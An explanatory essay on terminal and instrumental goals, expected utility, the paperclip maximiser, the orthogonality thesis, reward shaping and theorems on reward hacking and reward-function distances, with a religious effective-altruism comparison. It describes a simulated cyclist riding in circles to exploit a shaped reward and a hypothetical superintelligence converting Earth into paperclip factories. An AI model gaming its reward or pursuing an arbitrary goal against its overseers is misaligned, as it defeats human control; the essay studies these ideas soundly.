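# How different terminal goals change what the same means-end reasoning recommends

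## What are terminal goals, means-end reasoning and the paperclip maximiser?

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to achieve something else. An agent links the two through means-end reasoning, in which it predicts what each available action would lead to and picks the one that best serves its goal. The paperclip maximiser is an imagined agent that reasons this way flawlessly and whose only terminal goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used it since 2003 to argue that an agent's skill at reasoning about means is separable from its ends. If they are right, agents that reason in the same way about the same options could choose very different actions depending on whether they want human welfare, closeness to God or paperclips.

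"Final goal" and "terminal value" are other names for a terminal goal.

### Means and ends

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes someone who wants chocolate. She plans to drive to the supermarket to get some, so she puts her car keys in her pocket. Then she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. She no longer has a reason to drive to the supermarket, and so no reason to get into the car or carry the keys. She puts them down and orders a chocolate pizza. The news changed her instrumental goals, but her terminal goal was still to get chocolate.

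People rarely confuse ends with means in practice, but they do when they talk about them. Yudkowsky attributes this partly to English, which uses "want" both for keeping a sick sister alive and for giving her penicillin, though only the first is an end in itself. Someone who came to believe that penicillin would kill her sister would fight to keep her sister from getting it.

Whether something is a means or an end depends on the agent that wants it. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives plastic as its example of an instrumental goal, since humanity makes a great deal of it but does not love it. An agent that did love plastic would want it as a terminal goal.

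### A decision system in four parts

To get away from the ambiguities of English, Yudkowsky describes an idealised decision-maker with only four elements:

- a list of possible outcomes: the sister lives, the sister dies;
- a list of possible actions: give penicillin, withhold it;
- a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number for how well it satisfies the terminal goal: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
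- a conditional probability function P, which gives the probability of each outcome for each action. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3.

The function P is the agent's world model, its beliefs about which outcomes each action would bring and how probably. The agent scores each action by its expected utility, the average utility of the action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

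$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a) \times U(o)$$

Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and takes the highest.

The terminal goal appears only in the term U of this formula. Suppose we replace the loving sibling with an heir who wants the sister dead, and change nothing else. Now U is 0 if she lives and 1 if she dies. Giving penicillin scores 0.1 and withholding it scores 0.7, so the ranking reverses. The heir knows as much about penicillin as the sibling does and has made no arithmetic mistake.

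Changing P can also reverse the ranking. Yudkowsky imagines someone who believes that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure. She would withhold the drug even from a sister she loves, so an onlooker cannot tell from the act alone whether it comes from malice or a false belief. Yudkowsky makes the same point about politics, where two people who disagree about banning guns may both want less crime and differ only about what a ban would do. Showing that different goals produce different rankings therefore requires holding the world model fixed, since the difference may otherwise come from beliefs.

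For an ideal reasoner, the goal enters only through U, but this is only approximately true for a reasoner that must choose what to learn. The outcomes "she lives" and "she dies" contain no information about paperclips, so a paperclip maximiser could not put numbers on them until somebody split them more finely. This is not a problem in the ideal case, since the list of outcomes can be as detailed as anyone likes and every agent can share it. But a real reasoner has limited time and would presumably study the parts of the world that matter to its goal, so a paperclip maximiser would end up knowing a lot about steel wire.

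The scheme has no instrumental goals, because actions lead directly to outcomes. Yudkowsky explains that instrumental goals return once the agent represents how events cause other events. If some state B reliably leads to C, an agent that wants C can save itself work by looking for ways to reach B. B is then an instrumental goal, but it is useful only while it still leads to C. Someone who wants to get into her car to drive to the supermarket doesn't rip the door off with a steam shovel, because getting in that way may not let her drive there.

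The formula also distinguishes utility, which belongs to outcomes, from expected utility, which belongs to actions. People often confuse the two. Yudkowsky gives the example of a philosopher who maintains that everyone is selfish. Told of a mother who died pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she still did what she valued most. This is true in the sense that her action had the highest expected utility for her. But the same is true of every choice by an agent that maximises expected utility, including a paperclip maximiser, so it doesn't show what the agent wants. The mother's utility function assigned a high value to a future in which her son was alive and she was dead.

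Yudkowsky says this is a sketch, not a practical way to build a system. If each "action" stands for a whole plan, the number of plans grows exponentially with their length, and no computer could score them all. Engineers who train AI systems by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, use a function similar to U. This reward function scores states or actions at each step.

### Where the paperclips came from

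Yudkowsky gives the imagined agent an exact utility function in *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong. Utility is linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One clip that lasts a thousand years counts as much as a thousand clips that last a year each, and the billionth clip adds as much as the first. The agent only has to prefer, of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. It need not be omniscient or find the best possible action.

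Yudkowsky makes the same point without mathematics in a podcast interview that his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). He describes a paperclip maximiser using two factual questions: how many paperclips would result from following a given policy (a complete rule for what to do in every situation), and which policy leads to a very large number of them. A system that keeps working out the answers and acting on them is a paperclip maximiser, and it doesn't need to hold the opinion that paperclips are good.

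In the same interview he imagines a being from another dimension that offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip people make. People would pursue this cleverly, continuing to harvest food and researching better ways to make paperclips. Paperclips would be an instrumental goal for them and are the terminal goal for the maximiser, but both would face the same problem of how to get a lot of paperclips.

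It is uncertain who thought of the example first. The earliest public use anyone seems to have found is a passing mention in Yudkowsky's message of 11 March 2003 to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used paperclips in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a paper he presented at a conference that summer and must have written some time earlier. The paper cites Yudkowsky on two other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips. When asked in the interview whether the idea was Bostrom's, Yudkowsky answered "As far as I know, it's me", but then said it could still be Bostrom. LessWrong's wiki once attributed the example to conversations between the two men around 2003, but an editor later changed this to Yudkowsky's mailing-list post.

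The two men differ on what the example was for. Bostrom uses paperclips twice. He first uses them to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, might be content to serve humanity, or its sole goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible. He later uses them to describe an accident, in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a bad mistake in designing a machine's goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

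In the MIRI interview, Yudkowsky recalls that he was answering someone who had asked what right humans have to constrain things smarter than themselves, since whatever such things create will surely be worthwhile. He replied that an AI might end up with a utility function picked more or less at random, which happened to be maximised by tiny molecular shapes like paperclips. He complains that retelling has turned this into a story about a factory whose owners foolishly ordered a machine to make paperclips. He thinks nobody at a serious laboratory would do that; his worry was that it is technically hard to give an AI any chosen goal and have it keep that goal.

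LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* reflects the disagreement in its title, which was changed to "squiggle" in an attempt to stop readers picturing a paperclip factory. In the popular version, people give the machine the wrong goal, which is called a failure of outer alignment. Yudkowsky meant a failure of inner alignment, in which people give the machine a goal other than making paperclips, but its internal processes settle on an arbitrary one.

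An agent's U and P determine how it ranks actions, however it came by them. Their history matters a good deal when estimating how likely such an agent is, but that is a separate question.

According to LessWrong, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. But such a pointless goal makes people suspect that the agent must be stupid. Yudkowsky reports hearing this reaction from people who respect intelligence, who ask why something so clever would only be making paperclips.

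### A terminal goal that people do hold

The paperclip maximiser is invented, but many religious people would say they want closeness to God above everything else, and want other things for its sake. A believer may fast, pray and give money to charity, and each of these can be a means to her goal, like the car keys for the woman who wanted chocolate. Her neighbour, who has no religion and wants people to be well fed and healthy, may give the same sum to the same charity. Their terminal goals differ, so they might respond differently if the charity turned out to be useless to the poor. The neighbour would stop giving at once, while the believer might not, depending on what she thinks God asks of her.

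U is far harder to write down in her case because closeness to God, unlike paperclips, is not easy to count. Believers may also disagree about what brings a person closer to God, which is a difference in P, or about what that closeness consists of, which is a difference in U. Her goal makes it harder to treat the issue as peculiar to machines, because two people can be equally clever and well informed and still want different things.

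### Three claims in one analogy

The paperclip analogy runs together three claims that need different kinds of support.

One claim, which we can call the independence claim, is that reasoning skill and terminal goals can vary independently. It concerns which agents are possible. Its best-known form is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any terminal goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), which named the thesis, takes "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The thesis depends heavily on that definition, and someone who thinks real intelligence includes the ability to see that an end is not worth having will want to dispute it.

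The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume held a precursor of the independence claim. As Bostrom summarises him, Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, not even beliefs about what it would be good to do; a desire is also needed. Hume also observed that statements about what is the case do not imply a statement about what ought to be unless the premises already include an "ought". In Yudkowsky's example, the fact that it is cloudy does not imply that one should stay indoors. In the formula, no improvement to P can determine U. Bostrom thinks that Hume's view supports the orthogonality thesis, and that the thesis could hold without it.

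The ranking claim is that agents with different terminal goals rank the same actions differently. Once U and P are given, each ranking follows by arithmetic, and the heir and the loving sibling show that the rankings can differ. But a doctor who cares only about her fee, and who gets it only if the patient lives, will rank the two actions just as the sibling does. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with many different terminal goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, also counts against any simple version of the claim. The ranking claim does not depend on the independence claim. Even if no brilliant reasoner could care about paperclips, the believer and her neighbour might still rank their options differently.

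The size claim, that the differences are dramatic, does not follow from the other two claims. A ranking does not show how far apart the options are. Two agents whose rankings differ may disagree only about which of two nearly equal options comes first, or the best action for one may be the worst for the other. The raw utilities do not help much, because their scale is arbitrary. Changing the sibling's utilities from 1 and 0 to 10 and 0 would multiply every expected utility by ten without changing her behaviour. A fair measure would have to capture how much one agent loses, on its own utility scale, when the other one chooses. That loss depends heavily on the available options. If the only choice is whether to give or withhold the penicillin, the sibling loses 0.6 on her own scale when the heir chooses, and a cleverer heir could not make her lose more.

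## How can one method rank the same actions in different orders?

When there are only two actions, two agents that each have a preference either agree completely or disagree completely. A third action makes partial agreement possible. Suppose that three agents share a world model and a budget that will pay for one of three projects, with these invented results:

| Project | Lives saved | People brought closer to God | Paperclips made |
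|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Religious mission | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Paperclip factory | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The welfare agent's utility is the number of lives saved, the God agent's is the number of people brought closer to God, assuming they can be counted, and the paperclip maximiser's is the number of paperclips. All three believe every figure in the table and compute expected utility in the same way.

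The figures can be averages. If the nets had an even chance of saving 20 people or nobody, the welfare agent would value them as much as nets that were certain to save ten, because each extra life adds the same amount to its utility.

Each agent gets its ranking from a single column:

- welfare agent: nets (10), mission (1), factory (0);
- God agent: mission (10), nets (1), factory (0);
- paperclip maximiser: factory (1,000), then nets and mission tied at 0.

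The welfare agent and the God agent both rank the nets and the mission above the factory, and they differ only on which of those two comes first. The paperclip maximiser ranks the factory first and is indifferent between the nets and the mission, but a small change could end that indifference. If the mission's office needed a hundred paperclips that somebody had to make, the paperclip maximiser would rank the mission above the nets. It would then agree with the God agent on that pair, but only because the mission would lead to more paperclips.

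The welfare agent and the God agent agree on two pairs out of three, but they would still spend the money differently, since each acts on the top of its ranking and their top choices differ. If the God agent controls the budget, one person survives instead of ten. For the welfare agent, that is nearly as bad as the factory, which saves nobody. Their agreement matters only when one of their favourites is unavailable. In a vote between the mission and the factory, for example, they would vote the same way.

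The table leaves out the option of investing the budget and spending more later, which all three agents might prefer to any of the projects. An agent with other beliefs about what the mission achieves would also fill in the table differently.

### When two utility functions express one goal

Two agents can assign different utilities to outcomes and still have the same preferences. As in the penicillin example, multiplying every utility by ten changes no decision, and neither does adding five to each. In general, V is a positive affine transformation of U if V = aU + b, where a is positive. The expected value of V for any gamble is a times the expected value of U, plus b, so the gamble with the higher expected U also has the higher expected V.

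Conversely, two utility functions rank all gambles in the same order only if one is a positive affine transformation of the other. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet four consistency conditions, the agent chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, and that its preferences determine this function except for the choice of a and b.

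To see why, take the outcomes an agent considers best and worst, and any outcome x in between. Some gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p, and the worst otherwise, is exactly as good as x for this agent. The utilities determine p:

$$p = \frac{U(x) - U(\text{worst})}{U(\text{best}) - U(\text{worst})}$$

Two agents that rank all gambles the same way must have the same p for every x, so their utility functions are identical once we rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

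A ranking of guaranteed outcomes reveals much less. A second humanitarian, who cares about loneliness as well as survival, might give the nets a utility of 10, the mission 9 and the factory 0. She ranks the three projects in the same order as the welfare agent. But suppose both must choose between funding the mission for certain and a coin toss that funds either the nets or the factory. The coin toss is worth 5 to each. The welfare agent takes it, because the mission is worth only 1 to it, while the second humanitarian takes the mission. The value of p for the mission is 0.1 for the welfare agent and 0.9 for her, so they disagree about every gamble between the nets and the factory in which the chance of funding the nets is between 0.1 and 0.9.

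So if two goals are really different, some gamble will bring the difference out, but a short list of certain options may not.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

Agents with unrelated goals can agree by chance. If two agents each rank n actions in random order, independently and without ties, they put the same action first with probability 1/n. Their whole rankings match with probability 1/n!, where n! is the number of possible orders. For three actions, these probabilities are 1/3 and 1/6. For ten, they are 1/10 and 1/3,628,800.

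Two random rankings of the same actions agree on the order of half the pairs on average. With three actions, they agree on at least two of the three pairs half the time. The partial agreement between the welfare agent and the God agent is therefore no evidence that their goals have much in common.

Two goals can agree on the best option but rank the others differently, and the difference can stay hidden for a long time. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a machine that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the machine goes to A and looks reliable. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

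The random baseline is only a rough guide, since the rankings that goals produce are not random. Having money helps with many goals that burning it would not. Another, less obvious restriction appears when agents choose whole courses of action.

### From single actions to policies

Most agents act many times, and each act changes what they can do next. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe this situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of starting in each state, and a reward function R that scores each step. Later rewards count for less because a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1.

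The agent now ranks policies instead of single actions. The value J of a policy π is the average total of discounted rewards that it collects, which we can write as

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a) \times F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here F, the policy's visit count, is how often the agent takes action a in state s if it follows π, with later visits discounted. The world model and the policy determine F, and the goal enters the formula only through R. The formula has the same form as expected utility, with visit counts in place of probabilities.

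*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which reward functions cannot produce every ranking of an agent's policies. The agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability, and at every step it chooses which room to be in next. The discount factor is 0.5. If the agent never chooses at random, it has four policies: always go to room 0, always go to room 1, stay put, or switch rooms every time. Four policies have 4! = 24 possible orders, but reward functions can produce only 12 of them.

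Only 12 of the 24 orders are possible because the policies share many of their steps. Whatever the rewards are, the values of the two "always go" policies add up to 1.5 times the value of staying plus 0.5 times the value of switching. No reward function could put both "always go" policies above both of the others, because their sum would then exceed that total. If the 12 possible orders were equally likely, two random goals would produce the same ranking one time in 12 instead of one time in 24.

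### Rewards that change nothing

Reward functions can also look very different and express the same goal. Engineers rely on this when they add extra rewards to guide a learning system, but this practice, called reward shaping, can go badly wrong. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that must travel along a row of places to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives 100. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. It can collect more reward by repeating this indefinitely than by arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards its goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around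 the starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each step the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the bicycle example, which has no discounting, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row and 9 at the goal. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2, as it did before the bonus. The bonus adds exactly 9 to every route from the first place to the goal, however much the route wanders, so it doesn't change their ranking.

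The same cancellation happens in general. Over a long sequence of steps, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum collapses:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the potential of the starting state is left, and the agent has no control over where it starts. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best and the rest of the ranking survives too. (The sum requires bounded potentials and a discount factor below 1; tasks without discounting need extra conditions, such as an end state that the agent is sure to reach.)

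Ng and his co-authors also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in general. As Gleave and colleagues restate the result, for any addition that lacks this form, there is some original reward function and some environment for which none of the original best policies is still best. Such an addition may be harmless in a particular environment, but a designer would have to know something about that environment to be sure.

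This matters for deciding whether two agents have the same goal. Imagine a machine that earns reward for paperclips, and that also earns reward when spools of wire arrive at its warehouse and loses that reward when it uses them up. If the wire rewards follow the formula above, with Φ equal to the number of spools in stock, the machine ranks every policy exactly as a pure paperclip maximiser does, even though wire might look like one of its goals.

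Other changes besides shaping can also preserve the ranking of policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses a theorem of Skalse and Abate that two reward functions put all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The changes are potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. For example, a reward of 10 for an event that follows an action one time in ten has the same effect on the ranking as a reward of 1 for the action itself.

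For sequences of actions, these changes are the counterpart of the positive affine transformation. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping, since a potential equal to c/(γ − 1) everywhere adds c to each step. Whether redistribution preserves the ranking, however, depends on how likely each outcome is. If the event became five times as likely, the agent rewarded 10 for it would value the action at 5, while the agent rewarded 1 for the action would still value it at 1, and the two agents could then rank actions differently.

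### Why different goals must clash somewhere

A churchgoing stationer gives the nets a utility of 0, the mission 1 and the factory 10. The paperclip maximiser gives them 0, 0 and 1,000. Their goals differ, but they never rank any two of these projects in opposite orders. Both put the factory first, and the stationer prefers the mission to the nets, while the paperclip maximiser is indifferent between them.

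Their preferences conflict if they can choose between the mission and a gamble that funds the factory with probability 0.05 and the nets otherwise. The paperclip maximiser scores the gamble at 50 and the mission at 0, so it strictly prefers the gamble. The stationer strictly prefers the mission, which it scores at 1, to the gamble, which it scores at 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that something like this always happens. They had in mind a designer who gives a machine a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the one the designer really cares about. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

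$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

An agent that moved from π to π′ would then gain on one reward function and lose on the other. The definition is symmetrical, so it applies to any two goals and not only to a proxy and its original. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent if they order all policies alike. The theorem is that if two reward functions are both non-trivial and are not equivalent, they are hackable over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose their actions at random. (The paper's abstract puts this more loosely and leaves out the case of equivalent rewards.)

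The result holds when there are finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions, with at least two to choose from, and when rewards depend only on the current step. It requires no other assumptions about how the world works. Under these conditions, if two agents share a world model, neither is indifferent to everything, and their goals are not equivalent, they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

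The proof is easiest for agents that can toss a coin at the outset and follow whichever policy it selects. If two agents never contradict each other, some policy is best for both and some policy is worst for both. Mixing these two in different proportions gives policies of every value in between, so each agent values any given policy the same as some mixture. If the matching mixtures differ between the agents, a mixture halfway between them is better than the given policy for one agent and worse for the other. The paperclip maximiser values the mission the same as a zero chance of the factory, while the stationer values it the same as a 0.1 chance. The gamble at 0.05 is halfway between.

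The argument does not work for agents that choose afresh at every step and don't remember earlier coin tosses. In a corridor, an agent that tosses one coin at the start picks an end and walks to it, while an agent that tosses a coin at every step wanders about. For these memoryless policies, the proof uses visit counts. Value is the sum of visit counts weighted by rewards, so each reward function has a single direction in which value rises fastest, like height on a tilted plane. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the other. The proof requires only a set of policies with room for a small step in any direction.

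The clash remains even if we consider only good policies, on the grounds that a capable agent is unlikely to use bad ones. Policies whose value lies within some small margin ε of the best still leave room for small steps, and so do policies with only a little randomness. But the clash can be trivial for one of the agents. If all the policies lie within ε of the best for that agent, it can lose no more than ε, although the other agent might lose a great deal.

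By contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward function and almost any finite list of policies, there is another reward function, non-trivial and not equivalent, that never reverses the first one's ranking of any two policies on the list. Their example is a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms. The owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, while the robot is rewarded 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. The robot never strictly prefers a selection that the owner thinks strictly worse. If it were rewarded only for the attic, it would prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the reverse.

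If the robot can toss a coin, even its reward for two rooms can rank actions differently from its owner. The robot's reward gives 0.5 to a 50 per cent chance of cleaning the attic and 0 to cleaning the kitchen for certain, so it ranks the chance at the attic higher. The owner ranks the clean kitchen higher, valuing it at 1 and the chance at the attic at 0.5.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem about finite lists needed, which is that the visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. They do lie on one line if, for instance, the options differ only in how they split a budget between the nets and the factory. An agent whose utility rises in proportion to what each project produces can then prefer to spend more on the nets, prefer to spend less on them, or be indifferent. Any two agents that aren't indifferent will rank the splits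 in either the same order or the reverse order. The paper also shows that agents with the same reward function but different world models can reverse each other's rankings.

The theorem about stochastic policies guarantees only one clash, which may involve two policies that neither agent would ever choose. An agent in a Markov decision process always has a best policy that involves no randomness, so it never needs the random choices on which some of these clashes depend. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is "arguably too strict" and point out that a machine is very unlikely to solve climate change while it learns to wash dishes. They suggest counting only clashes where the loss exceeds some minimum, or weighting clashes by how likely an agent is to come across them.

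### Measuring how far apart two goals are

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to measure the distance between them. Multiplying every reward by a million makes the difference enormous but doesn't change how policies rank. Two tiny, exactly opposite reward functions differ by almost nothing, yet they rank policies in reverse order. A useful distance has to ignore scale, added constants and reward shaping, and depend only on what affects choices.

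Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward function to a standard form, which removes any potential-based shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of steps, and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards rise and fall together perfectly, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

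A choice among three projects has no sequence of steps, so there is no shaping to remove and we can calculate the correlation by hand. For the welfare agent (10, 1, 0) and the God agent (1, 10, 0), with equal weight on each project, the correlation is −0.34 and the distance is 0.82. The table below compares the welfare agent with three others. Its last column shows the most the welfare agent could lose if it had to accept any swap between projects or gambles that the other agent didn't object to. The loss is a percentage of the gap between the welfare agent's best and worst projects.

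| Welfare agent compared with | Pairs of projects in opposite order | Correlation distance | Largest loss from a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second humanitarian | 0 of 3 | 0.42 | 80% |
| God agent | 1 of 3 | 0.82 | 99% |
| Paperclip maximiser | 2 of 3 | 0.89 | 100% |

Counting the pairs of actions that two agents rank in opposite orders gives little idea of how much one agent's choices would set back the other's goal. The God agent is indifferent between the nets and a gamble that funds the mission with probability 0.1 and the factory otherwise, since each is worth 1 to it. Exchanging the nets for that gamble would reduce the welfare agent's expected lives saved from 10 to 0.1. The second humanitarian ranks the three projects exactly as the welfare agent does, but would accept the mission in place of a 90 per cent chance of the nets, which would lower the welfare agent's expected lives saved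 by 8.

The correlation depends heavily on which options are included. If we added more and more projects that neither the welfare agent nor the God agent valued at all, the distance between them would fall from 0.82 towards 0.63, although their goals would not change and they would still fund different projects. EPIC has the same weakness. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated it with a simulated particle that has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They wrote a misleading reward function that matched the true one everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. The distance between the two functions was almost zero when measured over the steps of an expert taking a good route to the goal, but 0.4 over a mixture of expert and random movement, which covered more of the area.

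If the collection covers the steps that both agents' best policies would take, an agent that has to follow the other's best policy loses at most a fixed multiple of the EPIC distance between their goals. But a large distance doesn't guarantee any loss, because EPIC doesn't take into account how actions affect the world. If the world jumped to a random state whatever anyone did, neither agent would lose anything by following the other's policy, however far apart their goals were.

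STARC, short for STAndardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that do depend on the environment. They remove redistribution as well as shaping, rescale what is left and measure the difference. The distance is zero exactly when two reward functions put all policies in the same order. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues proved that these distances give upper and lower bounds on the kind of loss in the last column of the table. That loss is the most one agent could lose by moving from any policy to another that the second agent likes at least as well, as a share of the difference in value between the first agent's best and worst policies.

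They also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The loss from following the other agent's best policy had a correlation of 0.856 with a STARC distance and 0.778 with EPIC. In a larger task, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was about 0.9 between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself, although the true distance is 0, and 1.7 between the function and its exact opposite, so the estimates could still show which goals were closer.

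## What would an agent that seeks closeness to God do?

The God agent could look up in a table how many people each project would bring closer to God. Real believers have no such table, but some Christians in effective altruism (EA) have tried to apply the same method. EA is a movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with the resources they have. Hautala and Roser report in *Utilitarianism and Christian Theology* that 86 per cent of members call themselves atheist, agnostic or non-religious.

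A Christian who borrows effective altruism's method has to believe that it will work for a different goal. Parikh, in *Is effective altruism too cold and calculating?*, defends this by comparing the method to a map or a satnav, which is useful only to a driver who has a destination, but which such a driver would be foolish to ignore. He points out that the Bible praises careful planning, as when Joseph stores grain in Egypt ahead of a famine. Neither point settles what the goal should be.

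### Maximising what?

In *Four Tensions for Christianity and EA*, Josh Richards is sympathetic to effective altruism, but he thinks that its original form aims to reduce suffering and put off death, and that a Christian can't simply adopt this aim. Saint Paul wrote that to die is gain, and that suffering produces perseverance, character and hope. Richards sees the task of Christians as cultivating eternal life rather than prolonging this one. Their aim still includes relieving suffering, along with a relationship with God and a community to belong to.

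Richards then worries that if eternal life counts for so much, an act that very slightly raised one person's chance of salvation might be worth more than any amount of mercy or justice. Evangelism, the work of persuading people to become Christians, would crowd out everything else. Some Christians reply that mercy and justice are themselves good ways to spread the gospel. Richards doesn't think this fits Matthew 25, where Jesus separates the saved from the damned by whether they fed the hungry and visited the sick. The reply makes feeding the hungry an instrumental goal, but Jesus seems to want it done for its own sake.

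Morell's *Perspectives on effective evangelism* cites rough estimates of the cost per baptism, ranging from $1,366 in Mozambique to $2,720,658 in Japan. On these figures, an agent that wanted only baptisms would move its money from Japan to Mozambique and get about two thousand times as many. Morell adds that a convert in an influential country might go on to influence many others, and that crude methods can backfire. A blunt billboard, for example, may convert a few drivers but put off many more. Christians for Impact's *Missions* favours movements in which new churches found further churches, because these can keep growing with little outside help. A secular charity might compare vaccination programmes in the same way, though its goal is different.

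### Values or beliefs?

*All the Lives You Can Change* introduces Christians to effective altruism. In *Announcing All the Lives You Can Change*, Bauman describes the book's main contribution as restating familiar ideas, such as impartial concern and cost-effectiveness, in Christian terms. Ozy Brennan, an atheist who claims to be a Christian only dubiously, wanted more. In a review titled *Christians and effective altruism*, Brennan argues that Christianity is "a set of fact claims" and that anyone who accepts them should come to different conclusions about what to do. For example, if the end of human history is the start of an infinitely good world, it doesn't destroy everything of value. If non-Christians risk eternal torment, evangelism is extremely important. Brennan also suggests that Christians might work to preserve the global church or to heal the split between its eastern and western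 halves.

These are differences in P, the world model, and they can reverse a ranking on their own. In the three-agent example, the nets save 10 lives and bring 1 person closer to God, while the mission saves 1 life and brings 10 people closer to God. Suppose the welfare agent comes to believe that each person brought to God gains as much as k people whose lives are saved. It now values the nets at 10 + k and the mission at 1 + 10k. The mission wins if

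$$1 + 10k > 10 + k$$

which is true whenever k is greater than 1. The agent still wants nothing but human welfare.

The agent doesn't need to be sure that converts gain anything. If it assigns probability q to each convert gaining as much as K lives, and otherwise expects converts to gain nothing, then the expected gain per convert, measured in lives, is k = qK. If K is 1,000, a probability just above one in a thousand is enough to put the mission first.

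Sampson, in *Effective altruism, disaster prevention, and the possibility of hell*, applies this kind of reasoning to people who don't share his religion. He argues that secular altruists who worry about catastrophes should also worry about what he calls religious catastrophe, in which vast numbers of people go to hell for rejecting the true religion. By their own standards, he says, it is at least as bad and at least as probable as many of the dangers they already work on. One reader of Sampson's summary replied that its probability is far lower, since stories about hell are just what people might invent to control others, and many believers reject them. The two disagree about how probable the catastrophe is, and neither needs to appeal to closeness to God as an end in itself.

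A welfare agent with a large k would rank the three projects the same way as the God agent. We could tell them apart by changing their beliefs. If both learned that conversion does people no good, the welfare agent would go back to the nets and the God agent would stay with the mission. Morell would presumably stay too, at least in part, because he thinks that deeper relationships between God and human beings are good in themselves. That is a difference in U, so Brennan's "fact claims" can't explain all of the disagreement.

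The line between U and P also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If an outcome is just "ten people join a church", someone who thinks that joining brings eternal life will give it a high utility, and the belief is hidden in U. If we split the outcome into "they join and gain eternal life" and "they join and gain nothing", the belief moves into P, where it belongs. Splitting outcomes this way doesn't work for every believer. Hautala and Roser describe a view on which a person's welfare consists in sharing in God's goodness, so the joy and the union with God are inseparable. For someone who holds this view, people cannot be close to God without being better off, so the welfare agent and the God agent have the same goal.

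Most Christians do not seem to put evangelism first. Hautala's *Results from a survey of 400 Christians on EA related topics* reports a 2022 survey of practising Christians in the United States and Britain. One question was whether they would rather give $25,000 to train and fund 25 missionaries for a year in a non-Christian country than to a charity that would use it to save five lives. About 21 per cent said they would, and 54 per cent said they would not.

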